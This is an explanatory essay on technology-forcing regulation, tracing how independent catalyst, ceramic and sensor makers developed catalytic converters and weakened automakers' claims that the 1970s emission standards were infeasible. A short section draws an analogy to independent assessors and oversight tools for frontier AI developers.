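# Independent suppliers and technology-forcing mandates: catalytic converters, airbags and AI oversight

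## What is a technology-forcing mandate, and why does it matter who makes the required technology?

A technology-forcing mandate requires regulated firms, such as automakers, to meet a legal standard that the technology they use at the time of adoption cannot meet. Lawmakers use these mandates when they want a result that companies have shown little interest in producing, and they accept the risk that nobody will find a way to produce it by the deadline. Governments have used them to reduce car exhaust, road deaths, power-station smoke and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

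Technology-forcing mandates have a mixed record. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) reviews the research for policy-makers and begins with two contrasting cases. When US regulators required electric utilities to clean the gases from their smokestacks, the industry predicted bankruptcies, but the equipment turned out to be inexpensive. California had to scale back its 1990 rule on zero-emission cars because automakers could not build such cars at a reasonable price.

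Some technology-forcing mandates may succeed because of independent suppliers. An independent supplier is a company that the regulated industry does not own and that sells a component, tool or service regulated firms need in order to comply. A strict rule mostly costs the regulated firm money, but it can create the supplier's whole market. The supplier therefore has a reason to develop what the rule requires and to tell the regulator that it works.

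### The 90% cut

The most famous technology-forcing mandate is the one the U.S. Congress added to the Clean Air Act in December 1970. Automakers had to cut new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide to at least 90% below the 1970 standards by the 1975 model year. They had until the 1976 model year to cut nitrogen oxides by the same percentage from the levels emitted by uncontrolled 1971 cars. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, translate these cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car had to stay within its limits for 50,000 miles.

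Earlier federal law had tied emission limits to what was already feasible. In 1970 Congress based them on public health instead. Opening a later Senate hearing, Senator Thomas Eagleton recalled the health department's estimates that safe air required cuts of 92.5% in carbon monoxide, 93.6% in nitrogen oxides and 99% in hydrocarbons. Congress drew on those estimates when it settled on a 90% cut, without first establishing whether an engine could achieve it.

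The 90% cut was a performance standard, a rule that sets the result and leaves the method to the regulated firm. A technology standard prescribes the method as well. Lee and colleagues point out that lawmakers can force technology with either, since a technology standard can require a device that nobody has finished developing. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, stresses that Congress left automakers free to develop their own device or license someone else's, which gave outside suppliers an opportunity to supply the technology. The Supreme Court also allowed technology forcing in a 1976 case about power stations, holding that states could set limits no existing equipment could meet where air quality required it.

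In practice the two kinds of standard can be hard to tell apart, because regulators who write a performance standard often have a prototype in mind. Passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, protect a car's occupants in a crash without any action on their part. The US rule on them limited injury to a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, but the transport secretary had already made clear that he meant airbags. For exhaust, the leading candidate was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust line in which a catalyst, usually a precious metal, breaks down pollutants. An oxidation converter turns carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. A three-way converter, which came later, also removes nitrogen oxides.

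Congress knew that it might have asked for too much. It therefore allowed a suspension, a one-year delay of the 1975 and 1976 standards that the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant. After an automaker applied, the agency had 60 days to hold a public hearing and decide, and it could agree only if four conditions held:

- the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
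- automakers had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information before the agency indicated that suitable technology existed.

An automaker that wanted more time thus had to make a case about engineering, and the agency had to judge it.

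### The firms that know are the firms that object

To set a sensible standard, or to decide whether to suspend one, a regulator needs to know what an industry could do if it tried. Lee and colleagues warn that a regulator who misjudges this may force firms to adopt technology that is needlessly expensive or doesn't meet the rule's goal. But the regulator has an information problem, because the engineers who know the most work for the regulated firms, and those firms gain if the regulator believes the standard is out of reach.

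In 1972, five vehicle makers asked the EPA to suspend its 1975 emission standards. The agency refused and the companies sued. Judge Leventhal (1973) reviewed the evidence in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Vehicle makers had tested 384 of the 500 cars, and makers of catalysts and reactors had tested the other 116. Only one car had met the 1975 limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, complained that companies often had not described the test car properly, had seldom fully explained their adjustments to it, and in most cases had not repeated the test.

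With data this poor, the automakers may have been hiding what they could do. The government had sued the four largest in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, and Time magazine reported in 1973 that environmentalists feared they would stall endlessly unless the deadline held. It is also possible that nobody knew what the technology could do. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* argues that a 1969 consent decree, which barred automakers from sharing emissions research, had left an "information vacuum" about the state of the technology.

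Carmakers' past claims that they couldn't meet a rule were not much of a guide either. Ford told Congress in 1970 that limits like these would stop it from producing cars after January 1, 1975, according to the website Resilience. According to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the car industry typically opposes emission rules as too expensive or technically infeasible, but in most cases the rules were phased in gradually or had a fairly modest effect on vehicle costs. This is a reason to discount such claims but not to ignore them, because the industry's objections may have been why the rules were phased in gradually.

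Bluffing also works only if the regulator might give way. In 1972 that looked likely. Leventhal wrote that the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use its theoretical power to shut down the car industry, on which about one American job in seven depended. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) models this weakness. A firm can improve its product early and cheaply, or late and expensively, and between the two moments the government may lower the standard. If the firm is certain of this relief, it does no early work, because the government will demand the same amount of late work whatever the firm did before. If the firm is uncertain, it can do much more. For example, when late improvements cost twice as much as early ones of the same size, a firm in the last round of the model that puts the chance of relief at one half does three quarters of the early work that would be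 best for society. Kleit uses this uncertainty to explain why automakers eventually fitted pollution controls, when simpler reasoning predicts that they would have waited for relief.

Kleit assumes that everyone knows the firm's costs. The problem gets worse when the regulator cannot tell how much an industry could have achieved, because an industry that decides its research jointly then has reason to underinvest. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, credits that result to earlier work by Yao but describes a competing incentive. A firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals may want a strict standard, because the standard hurts them more. Whirlpool, for instance, invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules.

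Leventhal saw a problem with relying on rival automakers to expose one another. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, but the cleaner cars of the time drove worse. If the EPA held firm and then relaxed the standard at the last minute to rescue a laggard, Ford would have needlessly tooled up to sell inferior cars. A catalyst maker would also lose from a late relaxation, but it sells no cars, and its best protection is to argue in public that the standard can stay in place.

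### Four things an outside supplier can do

*Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009), a study of the British catalyst maker Johnson Matthey, describes how the automakers' ignorance protected them politically. They were safe as long as every company had spent enough looking for a solution and none had found one. They lost that protection once an outside company had a workable solution.

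An outsider can contribute in four separate ways, and a company that does one of them need not do the rest.

Most obviously, a supplier can invent the technology. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report on the three-way converter for the US transport department, concludes that catalyst manufacturers led the development of the core technology, despite heavy spending by General Motors and Ford. Invention expands what is possible, but on its own it does little to solve the information problem, because a regulator cannot act on a device it doesn't know about.

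Proving that the technology works directly addresses that problem. The suspension clause gave such proof legal weight because it required the EPA to consider all the information available to it, not just the applicant's. The agency subpoenaed test results from catalyst makers as well as automakers. A convincing test is demanding, since it must use a real car, run on fuel that drivers will be able to buy, and cover the full 50,000 miles.

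Somebody then has to build the capacity to make the technology. A good prototype is not enough to equip a year's production of cars, and automakers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model year. The law let them argue that a technology had arrived too late to use. Leventhal's court also told the EPA to find out whether the industry could build enough complying cars to satisfy basic demand. A supplier can answer objections about timing and volume with a factory under construction, but not with a laboratory result alone.

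Lastly, a supplier can lobby for the rule. Catalyst makers could expect few sales without the standards, so they had to persuade regulators as well as customers. Lobbying for a rule is easy to confuse with proving that a product can meet it, because the same company often does both at the same hearing. But a supplier can also lobby for a rule that its product will never satisfy.

Such a company will not necessarily appear. Hart finds that demand for compliance can draw new firms into an industry, and lists twelve conditions that make innovation under regulation more likely but do not guarantee it, even in combination. They include credible enforcement, performance standards and regulators who understand the industry.

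### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an automaker could meet a standard but would rather not. Delay is worth G to it. If it pleads impossibility, there is a probability p that somebody refutes the plea, and refutation brings a penalty F in fines, lost sales and lost standing with the regulator. The firm pleads impossibility when

G > p × F

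Let G be $500 million and F be $2 billion. With no outside supplier in sight, p might be 0.1. The expected penalty is then $200 million, well below the gain from delay, and the firm pleads impossibility. Now a supplier drives a test car for 50,000 miles and publishes the results, and p rises to 0.5. The expected penalty becomes $1 billion and the firm does better to comply. The choice flips at p = G/F, which here is 0.25. (This version lets the firm keep the benefit of delay even when somebody refutes it. If refutation costs it the delay as well, the choice flips a little sooner, at 0.2.)

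The result depends heavily on the penalty, F. If the firm expects the regulator to back down and so puts F at only $800 million, then even a p of 0.5 gives an expected penalty of $400 million, and bluffing pays again. Proof does little to deter a bluff unless the firm believes the regulator will impose the penalty. Manufacturing capacity can make the penalty more believable, because a regulator can enforce a deadline at less cost to the economy when the necessary parts are on sale.

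The calculation favors suppliers, though, because it assumes that the automaker's plea is false and the supplier's evidence is sound. A supplier that will sell millions of devices if the rule survives has its own motive to overstate how well they work. The automaker may also be telling the truth. In January 1972 the National Academy of Sciences found that the technology needed to meet the 1975 standards was not yet available, though it said the larger manufacturers might meet them if they had suitable fuel and replacement catalysts.

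How much harm an exaggerating supplier can do depends on whether it is worse to wrongly refuse to suspend a standard or to wrongly suspend it. People close to the 1972 decision disagreed about this. George Allen, who sat on the EPA's hearing panel, argued that the agency could repair a wrongful refusal by relaxing the standard later, but probably could not take back a wrongful suspension. The court thought a wrongful refusal was worse because it could hurt jobs and punish whichever company had prepared best, while a year's delay would do modest environmental damage. Allen's view implies that a regulator can act on a supplier's promising but incomplete tests, while the court's implies that it should wait for stronger ones.

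The model also leaves out that regulated firms are the supplier's customers. According to Dexter, officials of the catalyst maker Engelhard told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped the company for publicly contradicting it; Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Whichever account is true, p depends on whether proof exists and also on whether whoever holds it can risk losing customers by publishing it. Dexter thinks the catalyst makers could take that risk because they had no other automotive products at stake.

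### The same question about AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. An oversight method is a technique for training, checking or monitoring an AI system to catch its errors and misbehaviour. An oversight tool is a product that carries out such a method and that someone could sell or give to a developer. The simplest method is to have people read what the system produces, but this stops working when the output is too difficult or plentiful for people to check unaided. Scalable oversight means methods that aim to keep working beyond that point, for instance by using one AI system to help people find the flaws in another's work. AI assurance means testing, auditing or certifying AI systems and their developers to justify trust in claims about them. An assessor is a person or organisation outside the developer that does this.

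Thorough oversight can require a lot of computing power and expert time, and can delay releases. A developer that expects these burdens has a reason to tell a regulator that a demanding method is not practical yet, and the regulator would find the claim hard to check because the developer holds the models and much of the test data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and proposes four levels of audit. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026. A law that required either level then would have been a technology-forcing mandate, and a developer that said it could not comply would have been telling the truth. Someone would still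 have to notice when compliance became possible. Assessors are the obvious candidates, but the paper describes an assurance market with immature standards, in which developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on confidential information.

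## What did independent firms contribute to the catalytic converter?

Independent firms developed most of the chemistry and ceramics in the catalytic converter. Several had started this work years before Congress passed the 1970 mandate, because oil refineries, warehouses and chemical plants needed catalysts too. But automakers also spent heavily on converters. Museums, award committees and academic studies still credit different people with the invention.

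### How the converter works, and how lead ruins it

An engine never burns all of its fuel, so its exhaust contains hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Platinum and palladium speed up the reactions of both with oxygen. In an oxidation converter, hot exhaust flows over a surface dotted with one or both of these metals. The reactions leave the metal unchanged, so a small amount can work for years. Because the reactions happen only at the metal's surface, engineers spread minute particles of platinum over alumina, an aluminium oxide so porous that one gram can have a surface of about 150 square metres. A converter typically destroys over 98% of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, according to Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999).

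Oil companies added lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking, but lead disables the catalyst. Environmental Protection describes lead coating the metal and keeping exhaust away from it, while Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible*, a history that quotes many of the engineers involved, describes lead and platinum forming an alloy to which oxygen cannot bond. When the catalyst maker Engelhard tested a converter on leaded gasoline in California, it lasted 12,000 miles. Carl Keith, who led the work, was convinced that nobody would pay $150 for a replacement that often. Even an excellent converter was of little use until oil companies sold unleaded gasoline, which no catalyst maker could force them to do.

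### Outside work before 1970

Eugene Houdry, a French engineer who had transformed oil refining with catalysts in the 1930s, began working on exhaust in 1948. He founded a company called Oxy-Catalyst in Wayne, Pennsylvania. By 1959 he had built a "catalytic muffler", a metal box in which exhaust flowed past 71 porcelain rods coated with alumina and platinum. Leaded gasoline ruined it, and automakers faced little public pressure to buy it. Before his death in 1962, Houdry moved into systems for indoor forklifts and industrial chimneys instead, according to Distillations' *Clean Machine* (2015).

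Universal Oil Products, which built refineries and made catalysts for them, began its research on car converters in 1957. Its first real opportunity came in California, where a 1963 law let the state require exhaust controls within a year of certifying that practical, reasonably priced devices existed. In June 1964 the state certified four devices. Three were oxidation converters from teams of outside firms, including a team of Universal Oil Products and Arvin Industries. The automakers had said in March that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, but in August they announced that they would fit their own to 1966 models. They retuned their engines, and all except Chrysler added an air pump. Dexter found that Chrysler's method cost less than the suppliers' devices and that the other automakers' methods cost the same.

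The outside firms had apparently brought exhaust controls forward by a year but won none of the business. Automakers could choose how to meet a standard, so catalyst makers could count on a market only if the standard was too strict for most automakers to meet by adjusting the engine. The 1970 standards turned out to be that strict.

Engelhard, a precious-metals company in New Jersey, began by cleaning the exhaust of forklifts, which can fill a mine or warehouse with carbon monoxide. In the early 1960s it worked with the manufacturer 3M, which had learned to roll corrugated ceramic sheets into a cylinder full of small channels. Exhaust could flow straight through this honeycomb while touching a large surface, which Engelhard coated with alumina and platinum. Engelhard's Carl Keith always had cars in mind, since forklift sales could not justify the cost of his research. His tests on unleaded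 fuel went very well. Although Engelhard was independent of the car industry, it did not want to push too hard for unleaded fuel because its main customers were oil companies. When President Nixon announced an early version of the new standards on February 10, 1970, Engelhard revived the forklift team. Keith and his colleague John Mooney led 33 people.

Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals company, had supplied Universal Oil Products with platinum for refining. In 1962 it formed a catalyst research group to treat fumes from nitric acid plants and smells from food factories. The group followed the Californian contest without taking part, and entered the car business only in 1971, when the new law was in place and lead was being phased out of gasoline. The company probably stood to gain from both the converters and the platinum in them. Dexter notes its close ties to Rustenburg, one of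 the two South African mining companies that produced all the platinum in American converters.

### Making the catalyst last

Engineers in the early 1970s would have preferred copper or iron, which cost far less than platinum. Researchers at Engelhard and at Corning Glass Works, a New York manufacturer of glass and ceramics, ruled these metals out because sulfur in the fuel poisoned them, heat made their particles clump together, and they oxidised hydrocarbons poorly. Engineers then had to use as little platinum as possible. Keith and Mooney eventually reduced it to 0.15% of the catalyst's composition. They deposited fine droplets of it on alumina particles, mixed the particles into a thin slurry and dipped the honeycomb in it. The coating had to expand at the same rate as the ceramic beneath, or it would peel off and blow out of the tailpipe.

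Johnson Matthey used a similar coating and developed a way to apply it in bulk by sending ceramic blocks on a conveyor belt through a waterfall of slurry. It had no engines of its own to test, so it relied on Ricardo, a British engineering consultancy, for engines, cars and testing equipment.

Engelhard claimed patent rights over the basic combination of honeycomb, alumina and platinum, which nearly kept Johnson Matthey out of the market. According to Tao and colleagues, Johnson Matthey challenged the patent, arguing that someone had already published the idea, and Engelhard ended the dispute by granting free licences to Johnson Matthey and others, so automakers had several catalyst makers to choose from.

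### Corning's honeycomb

The 3M honeycomb that had worked on forklifts soon crumbled in car exhaust. Corning solved this problem, although it had never worked on catalysis. It was developing a cellular ceramic part for turbine engines. At a meeting about that project, car-industry engineers asked whether a similar structure could hold a catalyst. Bill Armistead, who ran Corning's laboratory, soon had more than half of it working on converters.

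His staff tried stacks of glass tubes, ridged sheets and a ceramic noodle curled like a bird's nest. Rodney Bagley thought none of these would be cheap enough to make by the million. He proposed extrusion, in which a machine pushes soft material through a shaped opening called a die. Most of his colleagues said it was impossible. The honeycomb needed hundreds of cells per square inch, with walls perhaps a hundredth of an inch thick. A die welded together from tiny pieces would take a long time to build and would soon wear out, and the wet honeycomb seemed bound to collapse.

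Bagley's answer was to carve the die from a single block:

1. He drilled wide, round holes into the back of the block, where the soft ceramic would enter.
2. He cut thin, crossing slots into the front, deep enough to meet the holes.
3. Under pressure, the ceramic moved from the holes into the slots, joined up with the ceramic from neighbouring holes, and came out as a continuous grid of thin walls.

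The first brass prototype of the die made walls that were much too thick, but it worked, and Corning applied for a patent in November 1971. Its engineers then added methylcellulose, which let the ceramic flow through the die and stiffen as it came out. They used electric fields to dry the honeycomb evenly and varied the rate of heating in the kiln to keep the honeycomb from crumbling. Tao and colleagues write instead that Corning licensed extrusion technology from the British chemical company ICI. Bagley's patent supports the Corning version, though Corning could have licensed a process from ICI and patented an improvement on it. Either way, the method came from outside the car industry.

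The second advance was in the ceramic itself. After a cold start, exhaust reaches 750°F within 30 seconds. The middle of the honeycomb heats first and expands against the cooler outside, which can crack the honeycomb. Corning needed a material that barely expanded and could withstand running temperatures of around 2,000°F. It chose cordierite, a compound of magnesium, aluminium and silicon that melts at 2,650°F. No natural deposit was large enough to mine, so the team made its own from talc, clay and alumina, testing hundreds of recipes.

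Solid test rods always expanded too much when heated. Honeycombs from the same mixture sometimes expanded very little, but a second batch a few days later might expand as much as the rods. Late in 1972 Ron Lewis, a mineralogist, thought of a possible reason. Cordierite crystals are needle-shaped, and heat widens them much more than it lengthens them. If the needles in the good honeycombs all pointed the same way, most of the expansion would go harmlessly into the open channels. Lewis cut up honeycombs, examined them with X-rays, and found that most of the needles did lie along the length of the honeycomb.

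He then had to explain why the crystals lined up only some of the time. The clay consisted of flat plates stuck together in stacks, like coins. When the narrow slots of the die pulled the stacks apart, the loose plates could line up, and the crystals that formed in the kiln kept that alignment. The die for the solid rods was too gentle to pull the stacks apart. Corning began buying clay with the plates already separated and got consistent results. Another researcher, Irwin Lachman, found that cooling left a network of tiny cracks in the cordierite, which gave it more room to expand without breaking. Lachman and Lewis applied for a patent in November 1973, ten months before the 1975 models went on sale.

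By then Corning had long since started building its factory in Erwin, New York. It broke ground shortly after Bagley's first die worked, before it had a finished product or knew it would have one. The company normally took about 17 years to bring a complex product from basic research to mass production, but this time it had two or three. A competitor could have beaten it, or the automakers could have found a way to make engines cleaner without a converter. Corning designed the plant to adapt to whatever the laboratory developed, and kept going after a flood in June 1972 badly damaged a testing laboratory. First-year sales came to more than $100 million, according to Invention & Technology. Corning probably would not have taken this risk without a legal deadline, because before 1970 automakers had turned down every converter that outside firms offered them.

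### Removing all three pollutants

Nitrogen oxides need the opposite treatment from the other pollutants. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons must gain oxygen, while nitrogen oxides must lose it. Two converters in a row could do this, but they would be bulky and expensive. A three-way converter does it in one canister by letting the pollutants react with each other. For example, carbon monoxide can take oxygen from nitric oxide, leaving carbon dioxide and ordinary nitrogen:

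2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂

A three-way catalytic converter works well only when the engine receives about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel, close to the ratio that supplies just enough oxygen to burn the fuel. With more air, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with the spare oxygen, but the nitrogen oxides pass through. With less air, the nitrogen oxides break down, but too little oxygen is left to react with all the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

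The catalyst also needs rhodium, a rare metal that breaks down nitrogen oxides well. Several outside firms have a claim to this idea. Johnson Matthey filed a patent on platinum with rhodium in 1971, and Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973. Keith and Mooney developed their own formula at Engelhard, and the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *John J. Mooney* credits Mooney with the invention. Engelhard's catalyst for Volvo used about one part rhodium to five parts platinum. Mines produce only about one part rhodium to 19 parts platinum, so critics feared the world would run out of rhodium.

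The catalyst needed an air-fuel mixture near 14.5 to 1, which an ordinary fuel system could not maintain. When Johnson Matthey tried a rhodium and platinum catalyst on a Volkswagen Beetle, it therefore got only a limited reduction in the three pollutants. The German car-parts company Bosch supplied a sensor that detects whether the mixture is right, using a zirconia ceramic that conducts oxygen ions. *Ceramic Aspects of the Bosch Lambda-Sensor* explains that the sensor's voltage changes sharply at the ideal ratio, which gives a controller a clear signal.

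The sensor and the fuel system form a feedback loop. The sensor sits in the exhaust ahead of the converter and measures the oxygen left over from combustion. The controller adds fuel when there is too much oxygen and cuts back when there is too little. The mixture still drifts slightly to either side of the target, so Engelhard added ceria, a cerium oxide that absorbs excess oxygen and releases it when oxygen runs short. Volvo was the first to put the sensor in production cars, in 1976, and Bosch has since made about 1.7 billion, according to Bosch's *A key technology makes history*.

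Keith sent Mooney around the world in the early 1970s to persuade automakers to add an oxygen sensor, according to Seton Hall University's *John Mooney '55*. It helped that the three-way system could replace exhaust recirculation and delayed ignition, two older controls for nitrogen oxides that increased fuel use and made cars less pleasant to drive.

The table shows who supplied the main parts, mostly from Dexter.

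| Part | Oxidation converters, 1975 models | Three-way systems, 1977 and 1978 models |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Engelhard for Ford and General Motors; Universal Oil Products for Chrysler; Johnson Matthey's US subsidiary for Ford | Engelhard for Volvo and Saab; Universal Oil Products, and perhaps Engelhard, for Ford; the German firm Degussa for General Motors |
| Support for the catalyst | Corning honeycomb for Ford and Chrysler; alumina beads for General Motors | Honeycomb for Volvo and Saab; beads from the French firm Rhône-Poulenc for General Motors |
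| Oxygen sensor | Not needed | Bosch for Volvo, Saab and Ford; General Motors made its own |
| Fuel system | Not part of the converter system | Bosch fuel injection for Volvo and Saab; Holley carburetors for Ford and General Motors |

### What the automakers did themselves

As early as 1957, a research group set up by the automakers' trade association reported that oxidation converters were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. It cautioned against expecting them soon, because they warmed up slowly, ran too hot and took up too much space. The group also thought it would be more practical to invent a catalyst that tolerated lead than to take lead out of gasoline. It was wrong, though this was a natural guess for companies that did not control the fuel.

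General Motors (GM) made the biggest effort after 1970. According to Distillations, it put 5,000 people to work on converters. Dexter cites one observer's 1975 estimate that GM had invested about $215 million. The company hired Louis Hegedus, a chemical engineer who studied how lead poisons catalysts. In *L. Louis Hegedus*, Boer, Trainham and Sherwin (2022) call the development of the converter probably one of the largest commercial research programmes of the century.

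GM rejected the honeycomb and packed its converters with catalyst-coated alumina beads. A mechanic could replace worn beads without replacing the whole canister, and GM's own AC Spark Plug division could make the device. But the packed beads restricted the exhaust, which reduced engine power, and they rubbed against each other and broke up. Curbside Classic's *Who Put the Cat Out*, an enthusiast's history, describes fragments clogging the outlet and red-hot beads shooting out of tailpipes. *Improved Pelleted Catalyst Substrates for Automotive Emissions Control* (1980) describes how an analysis of catalysts from GM's 1975 test fleet led to beads that resisted poisoning better and reached the market in 1978. GM later switched to the honeycomb.

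Despite its faults, the bead converter went into every 1975 GM car, including small ones that could have met the emissions standards without it. The AC Spark Plug division built its ten millionth converter in July 1976, and The Henry Ford's *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division* credits GM with the first practical one. John Hrinevich, an engineer in the division, recalled that GM's president, Ed Cole, was a major force in persuading oil companies to sell unleaded gasoline on a large scale. Unlike any catalyst maker, Cole was in a position to do this because he could offer the oil companies a huge number of cars that needed the fuel.

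Ford contributed facilities and research. It let Engelhard use its Riverside test track, where 26 cars with converters were soon being driven toward a target of 50,000 miles; the programme eventually involved 400 cars. Engelhard's engineers badly needed this access. They found that the metal can expands in the heat while the ceramic honeycomb inside does not, so the honeycomb rattles, and that a cobblestone track could shake a converter off the car. Separate teams worked on extreme heat, starting the reactions sooner after a cold start, and contamination from burned oil, and all of them used data from the road.

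Ford's own chemists also worked on catalysts. Haren Gandhi, who joined the company in 1967, wrote landmark papers on oxygen storage and on poisoning by lead, according to Kuzak (2011), in *Haren S. Gandhi 1941-2010*. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Haren Gandhi* says he and his colleagues coined the term "oxygen storage" and showed how it could widen the range in which a three-way converter works. Invention & Technology, however, credits Keith and Mooney with adding ceria for this purpose. Both accounts may be right, since one group could have explained the effect while another put it into a product. But tributes and award citations tend to favor their subjects, so they are weak evidence of who was first.

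### Did outsiders develop the core technology?

Dexter credits outside firms with the core technology of the three-way converter. His summary says that "non-automotive" firms developed it, but his conclusions say that they "largely" did, which fits the evidence better. The main catalysts, the honeycomb and the first sensor all came from companies that no automaker owned. Even GM, which had thousands of people working on the problem, bought catalysts from Engelhard and later from Degussa.

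These firms had closer ties to the car industry than "non-automotive" suggests. Bosch was already selling fuel injection to Volvo and Saab, and Corning got its idea from a conversation with car-industry engineers. The firms were independently owned, but they depended on automakers for test cars, technical requirements and access to tracks. Dexter worked largely from newspapers, trade magazines and company reports, and had no figures for spending on the three-way system. His evidence is stronger on who supplied each part than on who solved each problem.

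Other accounts give even more of the credit to a single developer. Tao and colleagues present Johnson Matthey as the developer of the first automotive catalytic converter, relying on interviews with Gary Acres, who led the firm's catalyst research, and on his publications. But Houdry's muffler and the converters that California certified in 1964 came earlier.

It is harder to say what the automakers would have managed alone. GM might well have produced some kind of bead converter for the 1975 models without Corning, and perhaps without Engelhard, although it would have had to develop more of the catalyst itself. GM had less of its own work to draw on for the three-way converter. Early in 1975 its vice president for environmental affairs still called the device "a theoretical possibility", two years after Universal Oil Products had proposed one. Volvo and Saab did comparatively little of the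 technical development, in Dexter's judgment, but they agreed to build and sell cars with the system, which neither Engelhard nor Bosch could do.

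## How did catalyst makers weaken the claim that the standards could not be met?

Catalyst makers made it hard for automakers to argue that the technology for cleaner exhaust did not exist. They had more trouble showing that every automaker could fit it to every car by the deadline, and in 1973 some of their testimony helped persuade the EPA to give automakers an extra year.

### California, 1964

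California's exhaust rule would bind automakers only after the state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board had certified two workable devices. The automakers' trade association announced its 1967 target on March 10, 1964, the day before the board was due to meet. By then the board was already testing four devices from outside firms.

Ford was privately preparing to move faster than it said publicly. A Justice Department memorandum, included in the Senate Committee on Public Works' hearings volume *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), quotes an internal Ford document from this period. Ford's executive office had ordered the company to be ready for the 1966 models, but the document's author recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture".

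On June 17 the board certified the three converters and a fourth device, from American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy, that burned the pollutants in a flame. To pass, a device had to hold hydrocarbons to 275 parts per million and carbon monoxide to 1.5% of the exhaust. The board's staff agreed that the flame device met these limits, but they had no complete servicing plan, firm cost or adequate data on its performance beyond 12,000 miles. They recommended it anyway, according to General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a collection of official papers that the automakers assembled for a later lawsuit. J. B. Askew, the board's chairman, later told a federal grand jury that the board had not been satisfied with the converters either, but had approved them to force the automakers to fit something of their own.

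In August the automakers brought their date forward to the 1966 models. John Caplan, who ran GM's fuels and lubricants department, later conceded in an internal review that the certifications appeared to have caused the change. He added that the board had needed to exempt many combinations of engine and transmission, but the board estimated that these made up only about 2% of expected sales.

Some of the pressure came from Chrysler, a rival automaker. In July 1963 it applied for certification of its own system, a set of engine adjustments, and in early 1964 it began delivering about 1,000 cars with the system to Los Angeles County. In July a Du Pont analyst doubted that Ford and GM could hold out until 1967 if the board certified Chrysler's system. The suppliers' certificates triggered the legal deadline, and Chrysler's cheap alternative made it difficult to fight.

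Justice Department lawyers later decided that the evidence did not show that the automakers had boycotted the suppliers, because the automakers' own systems compared well on simplicity, performance and cost. In September 1965 the board restricted the suppliers' certificates because state law no longer let it count on compulsory annual servicing, and it doubted that unserviced devices would still meet the standard after a year. The certified devices were probably not ready for ordinary drivers.

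### The smog antitrust case

The Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit named the four largest automakers and their trade association. It alleged a conspiracy going back to 1953, according to Pop History Dig's online history *Smog Conspiracy*.

Much of the case concerned the automakers' joint research and their 1955 agreement to share pollution-control patents without royalties. An automaker that bought rights from an outside inventor had to try to get the same terms for the others. Automakers also asked inventors to sign a form that let every member of the group examine their devices. An outside firm therefore faced something close to a single buyer. It could not offer Ford a lead over GM, so Ford had little reason to pay for one.

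The department's lawyers also alleged that automakers had agreed to announce and install new devices only on shared dates. Their best example was a valve that returns to the engine gases leaking from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. Every company fitted it to 1961 cars in California. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit it nationwide on 1962 models, and a Ford engineer saw no reason Ford could not do the same, but no company did so until the 1963 models.

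Another allegation came from a witness who had heard that GM rewarded the parts maker TRW with larger valve orders for going slowly on an exhaust device. The lawyers checked the sales figures and concluded that growth in car sales could explain the orders. Because the lawyers had wanted to bring charges, their selection of evidence is one-sided, but their doubts about TRW and about a boycott are more believable for the same reason.

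The automakers denied the allegations and said they had cooperated to speed up research. Sharing patents can spread a good device quickly, so the 1955 agreement does not by itself prove a conspiracy. No court decided whether there was one. The Justice Department memorandum had recommended criminal charges, but the department brought a civil case and settled it in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order to which both sides agree. The judge entered the decree before hearing any testimony, and it contained no finding of fact or admission of wrongdoing.

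The decree still changed how the automakers could argue in 1972. It made them leave the patent agreement and give anyone who asked a free license to the patents they had already shared. They could no longer assess outsiders' patents together or exchange confidential research on pollution controls. They also needed the regulator's written permission to file a joint statement about whether they could meet a standard. When automakers wanted a delay of the 1975 standards, each had to make its own case, and the cases differed. Vinsel credits the EPA's hearings with finally establishing what the technology could do.

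### Engelhard's test cars

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, GM and International Harvester soon followed. At three weeks of hearings that spring, the automakers said the technology to meet the standards was not available for mass production. According to Dexter, Engelhard countered that it had road-tested a converter that met the 1975 standards for 25,000 miles and saw no reason why the device could not last the required 50,000.

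Ford disputed the result, although it had been developing this converter with Engelhard. Engelhard had run the car on gasoline with almost no lead and on engine oil that left no ash. Ford said that both made the catalyst last longer and that drivers would not be able to buy either in 1975.

On May 12 Ruckelshaus refused all five applications. No car had yet passed the full test, but he thought the technology was promising enough, and the deadline far enough away, that carmakers could reasonably be expected to comply. His decision was a forecast, of a kind that a 25,000-mile test could support.

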